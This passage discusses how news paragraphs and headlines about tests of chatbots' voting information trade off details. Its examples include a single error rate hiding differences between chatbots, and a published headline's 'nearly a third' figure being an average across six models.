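At sixty words, the paragraph still has to omit the exact model versions, the number of questions, the languages and any comparison with a search engine. Most voters don't need the version numbers, because they use whichever model the app gives them. A full article should include all four details, because nobody could otherwise repeat the test or tell when its results were out of date.

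A headline has room for even less. "One in seven chatbot answers about voting was wrong or outdated in October test" includes the task, the rate, the kind of error and the month, but omits the dispute, the advice and the differences between chatbots. Because it gives one rate for all the chatbots, ChatGPT users will expect too many errors and Claude users too few.

Real headlines often omit the rate as well. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) was apparently about the June test. Its headline continued "The Answers Aren't Always Right", which would be true of any source, including an election office. The line below the headline named Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and put the share of incomplete or outdated answers at "nearly a third". If that figure is the 29% from the June test, it is the average for six chatbots, and the three named in the line averaged about 21%.

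An editor with room for only one point might leave out the error rate and print the advice: "Using a chatbot to plan your vote? Confirm the deadline with your election office." Readers wouldn't learn how often chatbots are wrong, but in the week before an election, many would find the advice more useful than the number.
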